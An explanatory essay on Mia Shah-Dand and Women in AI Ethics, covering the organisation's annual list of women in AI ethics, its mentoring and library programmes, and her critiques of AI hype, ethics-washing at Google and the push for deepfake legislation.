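# Mia Shah-Dand, Women in AI Ethics and the critique of AI hype

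## Who Mia Shah-Dand is and how Women in AI Ethics works

Mia Shah-Dand, who also publishes as Mia Dand, is a technology adviser and campaigner in the United States. She runs Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm that helps large organisations adopt new technology. She also founded Women in AI Ethics (WAIE), a volunteer-led initiative that tries to make women and non-binary people who work on AI ethics better known. WAIE grew out of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", a list she first published in October 2018. Since then, she has used essays, interviews and talks to challenge the technology industry's idea of who counts as an expert, the hype around AI, the promises companies make about it, and the attention given to predictions of human extinction.

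### The terms of the argument

AI ethics is work on the harms and fair use of AI, including bias, privacy, labour, surveillance and who is responsible when a system goes wrong. Shah-Dand defines the field broadly. Lighthouse3's *About the Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics* lists six areas: fairness, privacy, the jobs and relationships that automation disrupts, the social and environmental effects of AI, the safety of commercial autonomous systems, and threats to people's digital and physical safety from such things as deepfakes and autonomous weapons. The firm keeps all six together because someone with a narrower view can study the ethics of an intelligent system closely and still overlook the workers it displaces.

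Companies usually call putting AI ethics into practice "responsible AI". Marie Claire defines it as developing the technology ethically, and quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist in the field, who says it is hard to sell because nothing happens when practitioners do the job well. Shah-Dand uses both terms, and her consulting work is usually described as responsible AI.

AI hype means exaggerated or one-sided claims, hopeful or fearful, about what AI does or will do. Ethics-washing means using ethical principles, teams or events to make a company look responsible without changing what it does. Suspicion of ethics-washing grew in December 2020, when, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Within two weeks,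 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. Gebru had spoken with Shah-Dand at WAIE's summit that summer, and WAIE published a statement supporting her.

Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the risk that AI causes human extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe. People who take it seriously often cite longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction looks enormously valuable. People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since it would also kill everyone alive today.

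AI safety, the research field that took up this worry, developed largely separately from AI ethics. Ethics researchers came from law and the social sciences as well as computer science, and many of them measured discrimination in systems already on sale. Safety researchers began with arguments about machines that might outthink people and pursue goals nobody intended. Much of their early money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most efficient ways of doing good. The quarrel became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Gebru and her co-authors on the disputed paper replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that people were already suffering.

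Some critics adopted the vocabulary of people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Strickland asked Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing bias in facial analysis software, whether superintelligent AI threatened the species. Buolamwini answered that the x-risk (existential risk) that concerned her was "being excoded", meaning harmed by AI systems. She had in mind autonomous weapons and the slower deaths of people whom AI systems shut out of health care, housing and work.

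The camps overlap more than their quarrel suggests. Two of Lighthouse3's six areas have "safety" in their names, and one of them includes a call for guardrails on artificial agents, which a safety researcher could also support. The camps still disagree mostly about whose harm should come first and who should get funding and public attention. That dispute has outlasted the arguments of 2023. Kim (2026), in *AI’s Anti-Woman Problem*, urged policymakers who were getting serious about AI safety not to neglect the technology's bias against women.

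### Career and advisory work

There is little public record of Shah-Dand's career before Lighthouse3. The most specific account is her own, in the Association of Nordic Engineers' interview *Introducing Mia Dand, founder of Women in AI Ethics* (2022), given ahead of a talk in Copenhagen. She said that for over a decade she had led hundreds of projects across departments "within large organizations like Google, HP, eBay, and others". She gave no job titles or years, and her wording could describe an outside consultant as well as an employee. Some of those projects may have been for Lighthouse3's clients.

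Shah-Dand's experience is in getting large organisations to adopt technology, and she does not present herself as someone who builds models or as an academic researcher. She is therefore well placed to describe what companies say and do when they adopt AI, but she has less expertise of her own on technical questions about what the systems can do. She would object, with some justice, to treating technical expertise as the only kind that counts.

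Lighthouse3 sells advice on adopting and deploying new technologies responsibly. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, places the firm in Oakland, California, in *Mia Shah-Dand*; a later speaker biography from DeepFest, an AI conference, gives New York and California. The council lists Shah-Dand as a former member of the board of advisors of its Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative, so profiles that list her as a current member are out of date. According to DeepFest, she also sat on the 2024 programme committee of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, and on the selection committee for the social impact prize among the Abie Awards, which honour women in technology. She teaches AI literacy at Brooklyn Public Library through its University Open Air programme.

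### From a list to an organisation

WAIE's growth is easiest to follow in its own *5 Year Impact Report* (2024), which Shah-Dand edited with Jazzmin Chizu Gota. The report is for supporters and funders, and most of the figures below have not been independently checked. After the first list, WAIE held gatherings in Oxford and Silicon Valley in 2019, then started an online directory of experts and a mentoring programme in 2020. Around the same time, it recruited volunteers to lead regional chapters. Lighthouse3 named eleven leaders, including Shah-Dand, in seven countries, including Canada and India.

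WAIE is a fiscally sponsored project of Social Good Fund, a registered California charity, though profiles often call it a non-profit. The arrangement allows the charity to receive tax-deductible donations on WAIE's behalf, and WAIE does not need its own charitable registration. Volunteers do the work alongside a board of advisors, each of whom has an area such as policy, mentoring or media.

Lighthouse3, donations and ticket sales funded WAIE at first. Shah-Dand runs Lighthouse3, so the firm's funding is the clearest sense in which she has paid for WAIE herself. The two organisations remain hard to separate. The WAIE website carries a Lighthouse3 copyright notice, and Shah-Dand used a Lighthouse3 contact address when she wrote to the United Nations as WAIE's founder to propose that its Pact for the Future put the safety and economic empowerment of marginalised communities at its core.

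Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) says it first received foundation support in 2022, from the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network. With their support, it launched the campaign "I am the future of AI" in August 2022. According to a post on WAIE's blog, the campaign had a launch event on 8 March 2022, so it probably began before the foundations' backing became public. By June 2023 the campaign had gathered more than 40 accounts of how people came to work in the field, and WAIE later published a collection of them as *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024).

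The impact report's list of funders and sponsors also includes the Mozilla Foundation, Microsoft and two companies that sell AI software, Dataiku and Fiddler AI. It gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much WAIE depended on any of them. That omission is awkward for an organisation whose founder warns about technology companies' influence over public debate. It proves nothing about her independence, and her published criticism of the industry is direct, but WAIE could fill the gap by publishing brief accounts.

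WAIE's 2020 mentoring pilot was its most direct attempt to help people's careers as well as their reputations. It started during the Covid-19 pandemic, with support from Lighthouse3, and was for women and non-binary people entering the field or changing roles within it. More than 130 people in 23 countries took part, and WAIE names 28 mentors. Many participants had lost a job, an internship or an academic opportunity to the pandemic, and some said their university or employer gave them too little mentoring. Participants without a technical background valued mentors who also lacked one.

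WAIE gave no numbers for these findings and published no follow-up on whether participants found work, so the pilot is better evidence that the program was needed than that it worked. The program also doesn't seem to have grown, since the five-year totals to 2023 show 130 mentoring participants, the same number as the pilot alone.

WAIE's main institutional partner is the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research centre with ties to the University of Helsinki. The impact report's timeline dates the announcement of the partnership to 2021. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the same report reproduces an announcement from June 2022, and FCAI's *Diverse pathways to ethical and inclusive tech futures* (2022) also says the partnership started in 2022. According to HIIT's *FCAI and Women in AI Ethics team up*, the partners wanted more experts from the Nordic region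 in WAIE's directory and more of them considered for the list. They also planned joint workshops and mentoring.

A personal link helped, as Teemu Roos, a Helsinki professor who spoke for FCAI in the announcement, sits on WAIE's board. In September 2022 he co-hosted a panel in Helsinki at which Shah-Dand complained that women in AI work behind the scenes and "nobody cares because it's not making millions". Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar on the same panel, observed that transparency and accountability are already principles of law, including law unrelated to technology. Her point is slightly at odds with the idea of AI ethics as a new specialism.

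WAIE held its first annual summit in 2020, followed by two events in 2021, one each in 2022 and 2023, and a "Responsible AI Ecosystem Summit" in October 2024. Speakers included industry critics such as Gebru and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, as well as staff from Google and Microsoft.

WAIE reports more than 30 events and 3,000 participants in its first five years, or roughly 100 people per event. Its impact report gives two figures for speakers, over 60 in Shah-Dand's opening letter and over 100 later on. WAIE's articles had drawn about 28,000 views, and its YouTube channel had about 190 subscribers. These audiences are small compared with that of any large AI company. Any influence WAIE has had probably came much more through the people it put forward than through the size of its own following.

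### Publishing, events and activity in 2026

Shah-Dand's oldest regular channel is a weekly AI ethics newsletter, which Lighthouse3 sent out on Mondays. It is a digest of links and short quotations, with credit to whoever spotted each item. One issue covered a girls-only app whose AI gender check failed for trans people. In 2022 she told the Association of Nordic Engineers that the newsletter was meant to be easy to understand, because politicians and the public needed more objective material on AI than the industry gave them.

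Her longer pieces appeared on the WAIE blog alongside interviews and announcements. One responds to the news that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. In Women in AI Ethics' *I am giving up*, a satirical post from April 2024, she says that she is stepping down and handing the work to "a well-rested cis white man". But a month later she signed the impact report as founder, and DeepDive's *AI Ethics*, a newsletter item promoting DeepFest 2025, still introduced her as WAIE's founder and Lighthouse3's chief executive.

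In 2025 WAIE moved towards smaller online events. Its AI Ethics Book Festival on 28 March featured six authors (Women in AI Ethics, *AI Ethics Book Festival*, 2025). The philosopher Shannon Vallor opened it with *The AI Mirror*, which argues that today's systems reflect the errors and biases in the data people feed them, and the historian Mar Hicks spoke on how Britain discarded its women programmers. WAIE also ran reading circles and monthly expert talks. In July, Brandeis Marshall discussed a book on data and discrimination, and Shahla Naimi of the software company Salesforce spoke on AI and human rights (Women in AI Ethics, *Reading Circle*, 2025). A webinar on AI in schools followed on 28 August (Women in AI Ethics, 2025).

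Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) shows fewer signs of activity in 2026. In January, the newest post on its blog was still from 10 July 2024. WAIE is most clearly active on Substack, a newsletter platform, where it publishes under the motto "Beyond the AI Hype". In May 2026, the entry *Women in AI Ethics Newsletter* on Reletter, an independent index of newsletters, showed 85 issues, the latest six days old. Recent issues included an attack on Substack's handling of hate speech and a reply to a reader angered by an earlier satire on AI influencers.

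WAIE may have paused the list. It announced the 2022 edition in December 2021, so on the same schedule the 2026 edition would have been announced around the end of 2025. In April 2026, the latest edition in the WAIE website's menu was still 2025.

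## Who counts as an AI expert: the list and the case for representation

Shah-Dand made the list to answer the excuse that there were no "qualified" women people knew of. According to Women in AI Ethics (WAIE), conference organisers and hiring managers usually gave this reply when asked why their panels and teams had so few women. WAIE's five-year report quotes the reply with sarcastic notes explaining that "we" means white men and "qualified" refers to a standard that keeps moving.

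The excuse assumes that few women meet the standard for an AI expert and that the standard is sensible. Shah-Dand rejects both claims. The list of a hundred names directly counters the first, because an organiser who has it can no longer plead ignorance. It challenges the standard only if it includes people the standard would have excluded, which depends on how the committee chooses the names.

### How the committee picks the hundred

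Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) published four criteria for the 2025 edition. A nominee had to identify as a woman, and WAIE stressed that this includes trans women. Her main work had to be on ethical or responsible AI, in at least one of the six areas of AI ethics listed on WAIE's website. She also had to promote both ethical AI and diversity, on her own or through an organisation. Finally, the committee gave priority to people from under-represented groups. WAIE's examples covered race, LGBT+ identity, disability, age over 40, immigrant or refugee status, living outside the United States, minority religion and low socioeconomic status.

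Under these rules, a woman who trains language models for a living does not qualify, however good she is, and neither does a fairness researcher with no interest in promoting diversity. In September 2023 Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) had to remind would-be members that the "ethics" in its name was what mattered. But the priority groups are so broad that every woman outside the United States belongs to at least one, and WAIE does not say how it weighs one against another. None of the criteria covers the quality of a nominee's work. The committee presumably considers it, but a rejected nominee could not tell from the rules what she had lacked.

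The list is unranked, and WAIE contrasts it with industry lists full of "influencers". AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026*, by comparison, honours senior executives, and its criteria include their seniority and the scale and market impact of their companies. Few of the academics and campaigners on WAIE's list would be likely to qualify.

WAIE also aims to choose 100 new people each year. Its website menu shows seven editions, labelled 2019 to 2025, so about 700 people should have appeared by now. If earlier listees are excluded, as the aim implies, an edition is not a list of the hundred leading women in the field that year. Established figures have a separate Hall of Fame, which had 40 names in the five-year report, including Buolamwini and Gebru.

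Nominations for the 2025 list closed on 24 December 2024. The committee had from 1 to 25 January to review them, and WAIE scheduled the announcement for 30 January. According to *Giulia Trojano recognised in the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™ 2025*, a notice from the law firm Hausfeld about its London associate, there were 800 nominations for the 100 places. That is a success rate of one in eight, or somewhat higher per person if some women were nominated more than once. A committee member who read every nomination would have had to read 32 a day, including weekends. At that rate, she could have checked each nominee's public record but would have had little time to read the nominee's work.

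The committee had eight members: Shah-Dand and seven of the eight advisers named on the Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) board page. Committee members cannot appear on the list, a rule that WAIE says prevents conflicts of interest. The rule does not cover other ties to the organisation. The 2022 list included at least three mentors from the 2020 pilot, and one of them, Chhavi Chauhan, was on the committee by 2025. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and there is no sign that anyone got a place as a favour, but WAIE could easily publish such links.

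In May 2026 the home page of Women in AI Ethics still described the list as annual but announced no 2026 edition.

### The directory and the "expert" test

The list is of limited use to someone who needs a speaker at short notice, because it has only a hundred names, chosen for merit and background rather than availability. WAIE's online directory is more practical. It is free and listed more than 900 women and non-binary people by 2023. Its six areas are meant to bring in people from outside computing. WAIE's five-year report gives no figures for how many organisers or recruiters found someone through the directory, so the directory's size is the only measure of its success.

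The "I am the future of AI" campaign aimed to change the picture that comes to mind when people hear the word "expert". In the essay that launched it, Shah-Dand described typing "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert" into DALL·E mini, a free image generator now called Craiyon. Every prompt produced blurry pictures of white men.

This was a demonstration rather than a study, and she did not report how many images she made. But other people got similar results with stronger models. For *Reproducing inequality*, staff of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion the prompts "engineer", "scientist", "mathematician" and "IT expert". Between 75% and 100% of the pictures showed men. Whether that exaggerates reality depends on the comparison. Women make up about a third of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM),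 by the figure WAIE uses, so pictures that matched that workforce would show about two-thirds men. Pictures that matched European technology jobs would show about four-fifths men, which is within the range UNDP found. Shah-Dand's prompt, "expert" on its own, suits her purpose better because it doesn't name a male-dominated occupation. All these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

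### Is technical skill too narrow a test?

Shah-Dand makes the argument behind the list and the campaign in pieces, across reports, posts and interviews. She argues that people define AI expertise too narrowly, as technical skill, and therefore overlook qualified women. In her view, the resulting systems harm the people left out, so visibility, hiring and funding have to change.

Shah-Dand told DeepDive that people should "push back against the stereotypical image" of the AI expert as a computer scientist or engineer, since men dominate both jobs. She wanted nurses and teachers to have a say over AI in hospitals and schools, rather than technologists who don't know those settings. According to WAIE's five-year report, the technology industry also looks down on the humanities and social sciences, which have more women.

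The stereotype exists. In *Who makes AI*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues counted 116 AI professionals in influential films, of whom nine were female. (Dihal is in WAIE's Hall of Fame and was one of its mentors.) In the collected campaign profiles published by Women in AI Ethics, the entrepreneur Areeya Lila describes a narrower version of the same problem. She trained as a mechanical engineer but has not written code for years, and investors no longer count her as "technical".

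How far Shah-Dand is right depends on what the expert is needed to do. A nurse may well know better than an engineer whether a warning system will work on a busy ward, and a lawyer is the right person to ask who is liable when it fails. But neither can establish how often the system misses a dying patient without someone who can test it. Buolamwini, Shah-Dand's own favourite example, measured the errors of commercial facial recognition and showed that it was less accurate for dark-skinned women. Her work is a strong reason to listen to women in computer science, but a weaker reason to think that computer science matters less than people suppose.

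A wider definition also needs some test of competence, or anyone who claims to be an expert will count as one. In January 2024, WAIE itself remarked on its blog about a surge of people adding "AI Ethicist" to their professional titles.

### Overlooked, or scarce as well?

Shah-Dand objects that the "pipeline gap", the idea that too few women study technical subjects, draws attention away from the women already in the field. Her best evidence is in *Big Tech attracts top women in AI*, a July 2024 Women in AI Ethics post about a study by the data firm Zeki Research. She had seen Zeki present the study at a Siemens event in Munich and wrote that it "validates our work".

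Zeki analysed 133,000 leading AI specialists in 109 countries and found that 23% were women. Their credentials were similar to the men's, and 62% of them had a doctorate. Shah-Dand pointed out that the study counted only scientists, engineers and researchers whose work had appeared at the top 20 conferences or in the top 20 journals, whereas WAIE also includes women from other fields. This limitation helps her case, because Zeki's figures imply about 30,000 highly qualified women even by the narrow standard she rejects.

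They also show that women are scarce. The share was even lower at leading American university laboratories, at 15% in Stanford's and 13% in MIT's. If an organiser drew speakers at random from Zeki's pool, about 27% of five-person panels would be all male, compared with about one in 200 groups of twenty speakers. A single all-male panel is therefore poor evidence of bias, but an all-male conference of that size is very good evidence that the organisers didn't look for women.

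European figures support the same conclusion. McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* reports that girls make up about half of STEM pupils in early high school, women make up about a third of STEM bachelor's students, and women held 19% of technology jobs in 2025. Shah-Dand thinks the pipeline gap, which is the loss before university, gets too much attention. The drop after university is closer to what she describes, because those women had already qualified.

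Zeki found that as women's careers advanced, their visibility and recognition fell 30% behind those of their peers, according to its announcement on PR Newswire. It is hard to know what 30% less visibility means in practice, but women in the industry report something similar. Oliver Wyman's *AI Will Reward Businesses That Prioritise Women in Tech*, based on a survey of more than 500 women, concludes that women leave British technology jobs because their talent goes unseen and their progress stalls, rather than to care for families. Oliver Wyman is a consultancy that advises companies on such matters, so it has an interest in the finding.

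Shah-Dand's title refers to another of Zeki's results. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft attract the most women, but about 60% of new employees leave within two years, while women stay longer at smaller companies. She gives no matching figure for men, so the high turnover may not be specific to women. Their next jobs are better evidence of a difference, because men who leave one large company tend to join another, while women tend to go back to academia.

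Widening the definition of expertise would not help all of these women. Alva Markelius, a robotics researcher profiled by the campaign, had the technical background the industry asks for, but people still told her to wear less make-up because it was "distracting in tech and AI".

### Does exclusion make AI worse?

On 12 September 2023, after speaking on a panel about responsible AI and innovation at the Toronto International Film Festival, Shah-Dand published the essay "The key issue at the heart of responsible AI — which humans matter?" She returns to that question in much of her work. In an interview with DeepDive, she answered that a system that is accurate for a dominant group but makes errors for others is "unacceptable". Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost every system in use, since accuracy nearly always varies somewhat between groups. A workable standard would have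 to specify how large a gap is tolerable for each use.

She attributes the errors to the under-representation of women and minorities in the industry, especially among its leaders, which she says "shows up as bias in AI models". WAIE includes the same idea in its definition of fairness, warning against models that amplify "the biases of their creators".

This is the weakest step in the argument. Someone whom a system fails may plausibly notice the failure sooner. But Buolamwini was a researcher at MIT and did not work for the companies whose products she tested. Her work shows the value of diverse auditors who are free to publish, but not whether more diverse teams would have built better products. Biased data is a rival explanation. An image generator trained on millions of pictures of male engineers will draw male engineers whoever built it, unless somebody decides to correct for that.

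Whether anybody does so is largely up to management. In the Australian National University article *The death of inclusive AI*, the sociologist Thao Phan argues that AI models used to have safeguards to produce diverse images and that companies seem to have removed them since the 2024 American election. Its main example is a single ChatGPT picture of a chief executive, so this is more a suspicion than a finding. If Phan is right, a change in political climate altered the pictures faster than any change in staff could have. Hiring more women would then help only if they had the authority to insist on the safeguards. Shah-Dand makes this stronger claim when she asks for women in "decision-making" as well as design.

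Shah-Dand uses examples to support the link between who builds a system and how it turns out, but establishing that link would require comparing similar systems built by different teams. Much of the case for representation does not depend on it. Organisers who pass over qualified women treat them unfairly even if the software comes out the same.

### Whether recognition brings power

In WAIE's five-year report, Shah-Dand concedes that lists are hard to compile, prone to self-selection and out of date as soon as they appear. The 20 "rising stars" the report presents in 2024 are themselves out of date, since WAIE announced the same 20 in December 2021. Self-selection is probably the more serious problem, because women whose employers have a press office and know about WAIE are more likely to be nominated than the "hidden figures" WAIE hopes to find.

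She defends the list by saying that organisers kept asking her to introduce them to the same few famous women, and that it has spread some of that attention to other women. But when DeepDive asked her to name three women worth listening to, she herself chose Gebru, Noble and Alex Hanna, who are among the best-known critics of the industry.

Listees describe modest benefits. In McGill University's *AI Ethics in the Spotlight*, Renée Sieber, a professor on the 2025 list, said being listed opened her up to people "siloed in other fields like computer science". According to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt in the Hall of Fame*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt felt honoured to join the Hall of Fame, though she acknowledged that one could ask "what's in a list". Universities and firms also publicise their listees. The University of Tübingen's ethics centre, IZEW, for example, celebrated a listed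 philosopher in *Brilliant Woman in AI* (2025). Such publicity may help a woman when she next asks for a promotion. WAIE has not published a count of the jobs, grants or invitations that followed.

Mentoring may do more for the individual. Anna Danes, a consultant with degrees in communications and the humanities, says in the campaign's profiles that a few conversations with her WAIE mentor changed her life.

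The distribution of power in the industry has barely changed. *AI for All*, by the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, examined 426 executives at 39 AI companies in 2024. Women held 30% of leadership roles but only 10% of the posts of chief executive or top technology officer. No one could expect a list of a hundred ethicists to change that, and Shah-Dand herself says that the people in charge have to act.

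She asks them for money as well as invitations, including equal pay and more funding for companies that women lead. She cites historians, including Mar Hicks, who found that pay drops across a field when women come to dominate it. This finding raises a difficulty for her own programme, because WAIE encourages women in law and human resources to move into AI ethics, where she sees growing interest among women. If the historians are right, AI ethics could become a poorly paid, mostly female part of a rich industry. Equal pay within each job would not prevent that, because the gap would be between jobs.

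"I am giving up", the April Fools' satire in which Shah-Dand pretended to resign, is about this kind of bargain. Women in AI Ethics published a mock profile of her ideal successor, who finds a comfortable middle ground on every ethical issue, has a record of hiring diverse people into "secondary positions" and belongs to a prestigious institution or a big technology company. Experience of the problems is a "nice-to-have". These criteria are the opposite of the list's, which gives priority to people from marginalised groups and ignores rank.

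The joke is also a complaint about labour. Shah-Dand writes of years of unpaid work, cancelled family holidays and people who kept demanding more of her, while men with the right connections "fundraise effortlessly". On this account, the people best placed to speak for excluded groups are also the least able to spare the time. WAIE has the same problem, because its mentors, organisers and editors are mostly volunteers, and many of them are the women whose work she thinks the industry should pay for.

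## AI hype, company promises and the case for regulation

Shah-Dand objects to AI hype largely because it is free, while sound information about AI often costs money. Women in AI Ethics made this complaint in July 2023, when it announced AI classes for public libraries, and warned that false information can "spread like wildfire" under these conditions. Companies publicize their products for free because they want to sell them, but independent journalists and researchers need to be paid for their work.

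Price is only part of the problem. Much AI research is free to download, but most people can't follow it, so they need explanation more than access. Not all of the confusion comes from deception. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan brief, links sensational stories to uncertainty about what a new technology will be able to do. A free class on how AI works can't settle questions on which experts disagree.

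### The library classes

The "AI for Communities" classes ran online in 2023 and introduced algorithms, generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or video) and safety tools. Women in AI Ethics says participants also learned who built today's technology, how to protect their privacy, what to do when they meet AI at work or at school, and the basics of regulation "(or lack thereof)". The classes offered an "un-hyped" account of what AI is and is not, and covered its benefits as well as its dangers.

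One participant, who had been "pretty fuzzy about the whole topic", was grateful for a presenter who broke it down. Another planned to use what the class taught about the history of AI when making decisions about privacy, and to help people "confused by the panic news" on social media. The second comment suggests that the classes calmed fears as well as making people more skeptical of promises about AI.

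WAIE chose these comments itself and gave no attendance figures, so they show only that some people liked the classes. A short quiz before and after would have shown whether participants got better at judging claims about AI. The online classes would also have been hard to join from home without high-speed internet. WAIE pointed out later in 2023 that more than 44 million American households lacked it.

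### Ability, attention and credit

People who complain about AI hype may mean that companies exaggerate what AI can do, that the public hears only part of the story, or that the wrong people get the credit. Shah-Dand says much more about the last two than about the first. She recommended Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* to DeepDive as a way to "demystify the hype around AI", but did not name any ability that companies had exaggerated.

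WAIE tends to assume that AI is powerful. Its *New Perspectives on Development in the 21st Century* repeats an estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and adds that women in many sectors face a higher average risk than men. AI could do some of the work in an exposed job, but the job will not necessarily disappear. Huge round numbers like this are common in AI hype, yet WAIE uses one when it helps make the case for retraining women.

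Shah-Dand took AI's power seriously, so her argument has held up better than those of critics who dismissed AI as incompetent. AI has improved so much since 2023 that those critics have mostly turned out to be wrong. Only one of her descriptions of what AI can do is clearly out of date. She got blurry pictures from a free image generator in 2022, but current generators make pictures that many people mistake for photographs. The library classes would need more revision, because a 2023 lesson on what AI "is not" could easily mislead someone today.

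Shah-Dand told DeepDive that the popularity of generative AI had "overshadowed" the discussion of AI ethics while new tools were making online violence against women easier. Ethics may have a smaller share of the coverage, but total interest in it has grown. In "Ethics in the age of AI", published in January 2024, WAIE's advisers wrote that very few people had cared about the subject in 2018 and that they welcomed the growing interest. They worried about its quality, however, because many newcomers reduced ethics to a choice between good and evil or treated it as a technical problem for people with elite credentials. The generative AI boom probably brought in many of those newcomers.

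In April 2024, Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) released *The AI Ethics Revolution*, a timeline of contributions to the field. WAIE wanted to document the work and sacrifices of people whom "the peddlers of AI hype" had overshadowed. It also declared that the timeline's subjects had "completely debunked" the myth that genius men in Silicon Valley were solely responsible for progress in AI. Hardly anyone would defend so extreme a claim. A timeline of AI ethics can show who warned about a harm and when, which is useful if the press later treats the same warning as news, but it can't show how much credit those people deserve for the technology itself.

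### Google, Basecamp and the layoffs

The sacrifices WAIE had in mind included people's jobs. Shah-Dand published "We Stand With Timnit" on 4 December 2020, two days after Google forced Gebru out. She wrote that while planning that year's summit, she had never imagined they would be discussing the firing of someone so eminent. Her last Lighthouse3 newsletter of the year included the lesson that "ethical actions speak louder than eloquent speeches" and an article questioning the objectivity of AI ethics research that large technology companies fund.

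Google and Gebru agreed on much of what happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she had written the paper with six other people, four of them at Google. Google asked her to retract it or at least remove the employees' names. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff in an email quoted in ITPro's *Google firing Timnit Gebru is a step back for ethical AI* that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks for review.

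Gebru offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was ready. She also sent a critical email to a list for women in the research group, and management called the email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google treated her offer as a resignation and ended her employment at once. "Fired" seems fairer than "resigned", because she had proposed to leave later, and only if Google refused her conditions.

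Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, in February 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Mitchell announced the firing on Twitter. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. In Women in AI Ethics' May 2023 post *Changing the things we cannot accept*, Shah-Dand writes that Google fired both women "for pointing out the risks" of large language models. That is a reasonable reading of Gebru's case. A connection is plausible in Mitchell's case, since she was also an author of the paper and had defended Gebru, but Shah-Dand presents it as fact and omits Google's explanation.

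In spring 2021, Basecamp, a small software company, banned discussion of social issues at work as a "major distraction". Shah-Dand replied in a post on 4 May that the announcement was a reminder of how insular the technology industry still was. An employer can reasonably want fewer political arguments in the office, but a broad ban can also discourage people from asking whom a product might harm. At a software company, that is often both a social issue and a question about the work.

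She applies the same reasoning to layoffs. When WAIE launched its mentoring programme in 2020, it argued that fewer opportunities for women would lead to "lower ethical accountability for companies as power shifts to the employers". Someone who is afraid of losing her job is less likely to object to a product. By the time of the five-year report, Shah-Dand was warning that a new round of layoffs would hurt the groups already under-represented in technology. She cited a projection but gave no source or numbers.

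### When a promise is ethics-washing

Shah-Dand's rule that actions count for more than speeches is sensible, but it needs more detail, because nearly every company does less than it promises. A promise is ethics-washing if a company takes credit for it but gives nobody the power or money to keep it, or drops it as soon as it gets in the way of business. It is merely incomplete if it changes some of the company's decisions and the company is open about what it has not yet done.

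By this definition, Basecamp's ban was not ethics-washing, whatever its other faults, because the company announced it openly. In January 2024, after the press covered allegations about someone on an earlier WAIE list, WAIE's advisers promised to reconsider a choice if a nominee's conduct no longer fitted the organization's values, but they gave no procedure for doing so.

Fast Company reported that many watchdogs saw ethics teams inside large technology companies as "little more than PR", and that it was unclear whether such researchers had any say over products. After Gebru's dismissal from Google, Brookings published the opposing argument that companies generally brush aside outside criticism, so it matters that some critics have access to internal data and senior executives. Google's ethics team did real work, and the company adopted the team's "model cards", short documents that describe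 what a model is for and where it performs badly. Gebru's work had also improved Google's public image, as Outlook India noted.

The team's real test came when it criticised large language models, which were central to Google's business. Dean's procedural defence would be a good one if Google held every paper to the two-week rule, but the rule was a pretext if Google enforced it only against awkward papers. Either way, the team had too little power to protect its research once managers objected. It is fair to call the team an incomplete promise up to that point. Any later claim by Google that its ethicists were free to criticise its main products would have been ethics-washing unless Google had first changed how it reviewed their work.

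### Deepfakes and the law

If companies can drop promises that become expensive, the obvious alternative is a law. Shah-Dand's clearest call for one concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, video or audio of real people. On 26 March 2024 WAIE invited Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress from Brooklyn, to discuss the subject at Brooklyn Public Library. Brooklyn Paper's notice, *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and other AI-Generated Threats to Women and Democracy* (2024), listed the topics as watermarks, ways for victims to seek recourse, protection from image abuse, and AI literacy. It also warned that social media companies were cutting their content moderation teams.

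According to the notice, nonconsensual pornography accounted for 96% of all deepfakes. That figure came from a 2019 report, before generative AI made other kinds of deepfakes easy to make, so it was not a reliable estimate for 2024. The number of victims matters more than the percentage, and it could rise even if the percentage fell.

The conversation never took place because protesters disrupted the event. In Women in AI Ethics' *Fighting for OUR right to be heard* (2024), Shah-Dand thanked Clarke for staying to listen to them but objected to a man who, she wrote, claimed to speak for oppressed women while shouting down the women of colour in the audience. She did not say what the protest was about. She asked for "urgent legislative action" on AI-generated harms to women and democracy but did not endorse a particular bill in the post.

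The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2023) announced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in September 2023. The bill would have required creators to put a digital watermark on deepfakes and made it a crime not to identify malicious ones. A watermark may lead a voter to ignore a fake video, but it does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her. She needs the picture taken down and somebody held responsible. People who make such pictures are also the least likely to watermark them.

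Congress did not pass Clarke's bill before its term ended in January 2025. The next Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The act provides much of the protection needed against image abuse, but it does not require watermarks or give victims a new right to sue. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would give them that right. The Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, and the Democratic Women's Caucus then pressed the House to pass it too.

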